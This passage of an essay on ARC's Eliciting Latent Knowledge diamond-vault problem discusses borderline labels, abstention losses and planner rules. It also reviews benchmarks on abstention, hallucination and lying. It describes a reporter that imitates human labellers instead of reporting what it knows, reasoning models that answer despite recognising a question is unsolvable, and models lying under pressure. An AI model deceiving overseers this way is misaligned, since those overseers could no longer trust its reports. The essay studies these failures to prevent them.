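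Letting the reporter answer with probabilities doesn't solve this. A common loss for probabilities is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the reporter gave the label. A direct translator that gave "yes" a probability of one half in each borderline case would have a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69, per case and about 69 over the 100 cases. A human simulator that gave every label a probability of one would have a loss of zero.

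The harm depends on the labellers being predictable. If they tossed a coin in each borderline case, the human simulator would be wrong about half the time too, and the labels would only add noise. But unsure people probably rely on some cue, such as how good the diamond looks at the end of the video, and a human simulator can learn that habit.

The trainers could give the labellers a written rule instead, such as "Count the stone as hers if a solid diamond has been on the pedestal throughout." A direct translator could learn this rule and match all 100 labels. That would remove the penalty, but the reporter would then answer a narrower question than the owner's.

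### A more forgiving loss

The simplest remedy is to leave the 100 cases out. In ARC's sketch of the training code, the human is supposed to ask only questions she thinks have unambiguous answers. But she may miss some borderline cases, so Christiano and colleagues also suggest a more forgiving loss. To grade an answer *A*, the trainers generate an alternative *A′*. They give *A* a loss of 1 if it is unambiguously worse than *A′*, and 0 otherwise.

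For a rebuilt diamond, neither "yes" nor "no" is unambiguously worse. The direct translator therefore loses nothing on the 100 borderline cases, and its total loss falls from 50 to 0. But the human simulator's total loss is also 0, so the two are tied, as they were when every label was clear. The trainers still need some other reason for training to produce the direct translator.

ARC thinks removing the penalty is the easier half of the problem. A method that favoured the direct translator when the data were perfect should also tolerate some small number of bad labels, but nobody can say how small until the trainers have such a method.

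The new loss can also penalise bad answers too little. Suppose the diamond is still in the vault and the reporter gave that a probability of 10 per cent. Christiano and colleagues ask whether this is unambiguously worse than 90 per cent, since unlikely things do happen. Their solution is to have the predictor sample one possible course of events at a time and the reporter say whether the diamond is in the vault in that scenario. If the thief leaves with the diamond in his pack, "yes" is plainly wrong. The trainers can estimate a probability by repeating this for many scenarios.

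People can also be confident and wrong, and then even the forgiving loss penalises an honest answer. ARC suggests training a second AI system to point out how a label might be mistaken, so that the labeller can withhold judgment. It also suggests finding the few labels that most affect whether training produces the human simulator, then rechecking them or throwing them out. Rechecking helps if a labeller missed a theft, but in a borderline case it may only produce another arbitrary answer, so it is better to throw the label out.

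### "Borderline" as a third answer

Throwing out the borderline cases keeps them from doing harm, but it doesn't teach the reporter what to say about them. The trainers could instead let both the labellers and the reporter answer "borderline". If the labellers used this answer for all 100 cases, a direct translator that recognised them as borderline would make no errors.

Training a reporter to answer "borderline" works only if labellers don't use the word to mean "I'm not sure what happened". If they did, the human simulator would learn to say it whenever the video would puzzle a person, and training would penalise a direct translator for correctly reporting a theft. Labellers therefore need separate options for not knowing what happened and for knowing what happened but being unable to say whether the words apply. Even then, labellers can each be confident about whether it is the same diamond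 and still disagree, so trainers would have to compare several labellers' answers.

"Borderline" must also be scored as clearly worse than "yes" when nobody has touched the diamond. Otherwise, the reporter could avoid all losses by calling every case borderline.

ARC's idea of sampling scenarios suggests a way for the reporter to keep the two kinds of uncertainty apart. If the reporter doesn't know what will happen, its answer will vary from one scenario to another. If there is nothing settled to know, the answer will be "borderline" even in a scenario that specifies everything the thief does. Here is what an honest reporter might say over 1,000 sampled scenarios:

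| What the predictor expects | Yes | No | Borderline | What would help the owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody will touch the stone | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | Nothing further |
| A thief will shake it in a bag with a copy and put one back | 500 | 500 | 0 | Evidence of which stone he took |
| A thief will replace all its atoms one by one | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | A decision about what she means by "still" |
| The vault will dismantle and rebuild it, but only if a thief gets in, which has a 10 per cent chance | 900 | 0 | 100 | Knowing whether a thief got in, and perhaps a decision |

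### Why an abstention rule is not enough

Trainers often deal with uncertainty by letting a model abstain. Suppose the penalty is 0 for a correct answer, 1 for an error and 0.2 for "I don't know". If the reporter's best answer has a probability *p* of being correct, giving it has an expected penalty of 1 − *p*. The reporter should therefore answer only when this is less than 0.2, which means it must be more than 80 per cent confident.

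Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose stating this same rule, on a different scale, in the instructions for ordinary tests. A correct answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and an error would lose *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is the required confidence. If *t* is 0.8, an error would lose 4 points.

The rule works well for hidden cases. After the thief has shaken two stones in a bag, *p* is 0.5, so answering has an expected loss of 0.5 and the reporter should abstain. If a second camera then shows which stone he probably took, *p* might rise to 0.95. The expected loss would then fall to 0.05, so the reporter should answer.

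For gradual replacement, the result depends on how the trainers grade an answer that is neither right nor wrong:

- **They force a label.** The reporter may be able to predict with 95 per cent confidence that the labeller will write "yes". Answering "yes" then has an expected cost of 0.05, so the rule rewards a confident answer to a question that has none.
- **They count both "yes" and "no" as errors.** Either answer costs 1, so the reporter abstains. But it says "I don't know", exactly as it did about the bag, and the owner may waste money on more cameras.

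Changing the penalty for abstaining moves the threshold but doesn't solve this problem. The rule compares the chances of being right and wrong, so it cannot represent a case where the reporter knows everything relevant and neither "yes" nor "no" is correct.

### Asking narrower questions

The owner could avoid the word "still" and ask three narrower questions. Has a solid diamond been on the pedestal the whole time? Does the stone contain at least 99 per cent of its original carbon nuclei? Has anyone taken it apart or replaced any of it? After gradual replacement, the answers are yes, no and yes. After the thief dismantles and rebuilds the stone, they are no, yes and yes.

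This is more useful than a bare "borderline" because the owner learns which of the things she might care about have changed, and labellers who disagree about identity can still agree on all three answers. The trainers would replace the 100 forced labels with 300 unforced ones. They could also add a question about why the stone looks unchanged.

The drawback of narrower questions is that somebody has to choose them. An owner who cared whether the stone formed underground might not think to ask whether a rebuilt stone counts as natural, and that question would be borderline too. Narrower questions also have borderline cases. If a thief is removing atoms from the diamond, it is unclear exactly when too few are left for "a solid diamond". Such cases are probably rarer, and the trainers can leave them out or allow "borderline" as an answer here too.

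Narrower questions don't distinguish between the two reporters. If a thief fakes the video and takes the diamond, a human simulator will report that a solid diamond has been there throughout, with all its carbon, and that nobody has touched it.

### What the planner does with "borderline"

An owner who hears "borderline" can stop and think. But the vault also uses the reporter's answers to choose among a huge number of plans, so somebody has to decide in advance whether "borderline" counts for or against a plan.

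Suppose a thief is coming and the planner has found two plans. Plan A bolts the doors, which keeps the diamond safe 99 per cent of the time. Plan B takes the diamond apart before he arrives, stores the carbon in jars that the thief won't recognise, and rebuilds the stone after he leaves. This works 99.9 per cent of the time.

If "borderline" counts as "yes", the planner chooses Plan B, because it is more likely to end with an approved stone on the pedestal. The reporter has been honest, but the owner may not regard the stone as hers. A search through millions of plans makes this sort of outcome more likely, because it will find a borderline plan that scores slightly better than every clear one, if one exists.

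If "borderline" counts as "no", the planner chooses Plan A, which results in nine more thefts for every 1,000 attempts. That is a real loss if the owner would have been happy with a rebuilt stone. The loss is greater if no clearly good plan exists. For example, if a thief has already spent ten years replacing the carbon, every plan starts with a borderline stone, and the planner might not be able to approve any of them.

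Counting "borderline" as "no" also goes wrong if the owner asks the opposite question. If she asks "Has anyone stolen my diamond?", a "no" leads her to approve the plan. A borderline answer should count against the plan, however she phrases the question.

Even this rule lets some borderline plans through if the reporter makes mistakes. Suppose the search covers a million borderline plans and the reporter wrongly answers "yes" to one in 1,000. About 1,000 will pass, and the planner will choose one if it scores better than the clear plans. The rule still rejects 99.9 per cent of borderline plans, so it is much safer than approving them all.

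When a borderline plan is much better than any clear one, the planner could also ask the owner to choose, for example between a rebuilt diamond and a one per cent chance of theft. This seems the best policy when such choices are rare and there is time to ask, which there isn't if a thief is already at the door.

### Can good futures avoid borderline cases?

Counting borderline answers against a plan does little harm if good plans rarely depend on them. Christiano and colleagues think this is true of what matters most, keeping people safe. If the world is going well, it should be obvious that people are alive and healthy. Once that becomes unclear, they argue, "something has already gone wrong", so AI systems don't need to give correct answers in such cases.

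The argument depends on a cautious future in which AI systems look after people's basic needs and mostly wait for them to work out what else they want. A person might judge only the next 24 hours, using simple facts such as whether she will have enough to eat. She leaves later decisions to whichever future version of herself she trusts most, who does the same in turn. Harder questions, such as whether some alien form of life matters morally, can wait for people who understand them better.

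One objection to counting borderline answers against a plan is that beneficial technology may make borderline states common. Surgeons already stop a patient's heart to operate on it while a machine pumps the patient's blood. Someone who learned the word "alive" before such machines existed might have been unsure whether it applied to this patient. A planner that used that person's labels and followed this rule would have ruled out operations that save lives.

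If doctors learned to treat a brain disease by replacing damaged cells with artificial ones, a patient's brain might gradually become largely artificial. People could disagree about whether she had survived, even though the treatment did exactly what she had hoped. ARC could reply that wiser people will be able to settle this later, but she may not have time to wait. ARC also wants cautious people to remain competitive, which would be harder if they refused useful technologies that others accepted.

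The objection shows that a borderline state isn't always a sign that something has gone wrong. It is a weaker challenge to ARC's view that safety doesn't require correct answers in such states. The patient can ask how many cells the doctors will replace, whether they can reverse the treatment and whether she will remember her children. These questions have much clearer answers, which she can use to decide whether to go ahead. An AI system that answered them honestly would not have to tell her whether the person who woke up would be her. But it would have to let her approve a borderline plan, so a rule that rejected all such plans would be too strict.

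### Evidence from language models

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested whether 20 language models admit that a question has no good answer. Their benchmark, *AbstentionBench*, has more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets, which they sorted into six groups: unknown answers, false premises, outdated information, subjective answers, missing context and unclear intent. They made some of the maths and science questions unanswerable by deleting the information before the final question. Another language model judged whether each reply abstained, and it was right for 88 per cent of a sample that people had checked.

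Larger models were hardly any better at abstaining. Two models trained to reason step by step abstained 24 per cent less on average than the models they were based on. These reasoning models often expressed doubt while working through a problem and then gave a definite answer anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models can internally recognise that a problem is unsolvable without saying so. This is a modest example of latent knowledge, and it suggests that models sometimes fail to abstain because they don't report what they have recognised.

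A system prompt describing when to abstain helped both kinds of model. All the models in *AbstentionBench* date from 2024 or early 2025, so newer ones may do better. More importantly for borderline cases, Kirichenko and colleagues count a reply as abstaining if it expresses ignorance or points out that part of the question is unanswerable. A model could therefore get a perfect score without distinguishing the two. None of the six groups covers whether a vague word applies when all the facts are known.

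Kalai and colleagues think models guess partly because tests reward it. If a correct answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, a guess has some chance of scoring and "I don't know" has none. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit. They propose penalizing wrong answers, which would discourage guesses about hidden facts. But they say their definition of an error doesn't cover ambiguity, such as when a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and the model answers about mobiles. They also admit that sorting responses into "correct", "incorrect" and "I don't know" is a "false trichotomy".

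Tests of honesty leave out borderline cases as well. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) gave 30 models about 1,500 situations with some pressure to say something false. They also asked each model about the same fact several times without pressure, to find out what it believed, and counted a statement made under pressure as a lie if it contradicted that belief. Grok 2 lied in 63 per cent of the cases and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6 per cent. Models trained with more computing power were more accurate but not more honest.

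Every belief in this benchmark concerns a yes-or-no fact or a number, and Ren and colleagues deliberately avoided subjective or widely debated questions. If a model gives no clear or consistent answer without pressure, they record it as having no belief, and nothing it says under pressure counts as a lie. Suppose a model says without pressure that a rebuilt diamond is a borderline case, but under pressure tells a buyer that the diamond is certainly the original. That seems dishonest, but this scoring would probably not count it as a lie.

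Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test to the diamond problem in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They mixed solutions to maths problems with political claims about what ought to happen, and tried to get truth scores for all of them from Llama 3.1 70B. A good method would score correct solutions high, incorrect ones low and political claims in between. Some methods used no labels, while others learned from labels on an easier task, much like ARC's first training strategy. No method reliably did well on this test or the researchers' two other challenges.

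Contrast-consistent search, one of the methods, uses no labels but can still run into the problem of forced labels. It looks for a pattern in the model's internal activity that gives a statement and its negation opposite scores, and its loss is lowest when those scores are also confident. This encourages a definite answer even when the statement has no settled one.

Even with a method that passed this test, the owner might not be able to tell why a score was in the middle. Canavan and colleagues want middling scores both for questions that are too hard for the model and for questions that are too ambiguous. In addition, their political claims are unsettled because people have different values, whereas the owner's question is unsettled because it is unclear what "the same diamond" means.

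A more direct test would give a model a complete account of the diamond's atoms being gradually replaced and an incomplete account of a possible theft, then ask in each case whether the diamond is still in the vault. The model should answer "borderline" in the first case and "I don't know" in the second. Supplying the missing evidence about the theft should change the second answer to "yes" or "no", but more detail about the replaced atoms should leave the first answer unchanged.
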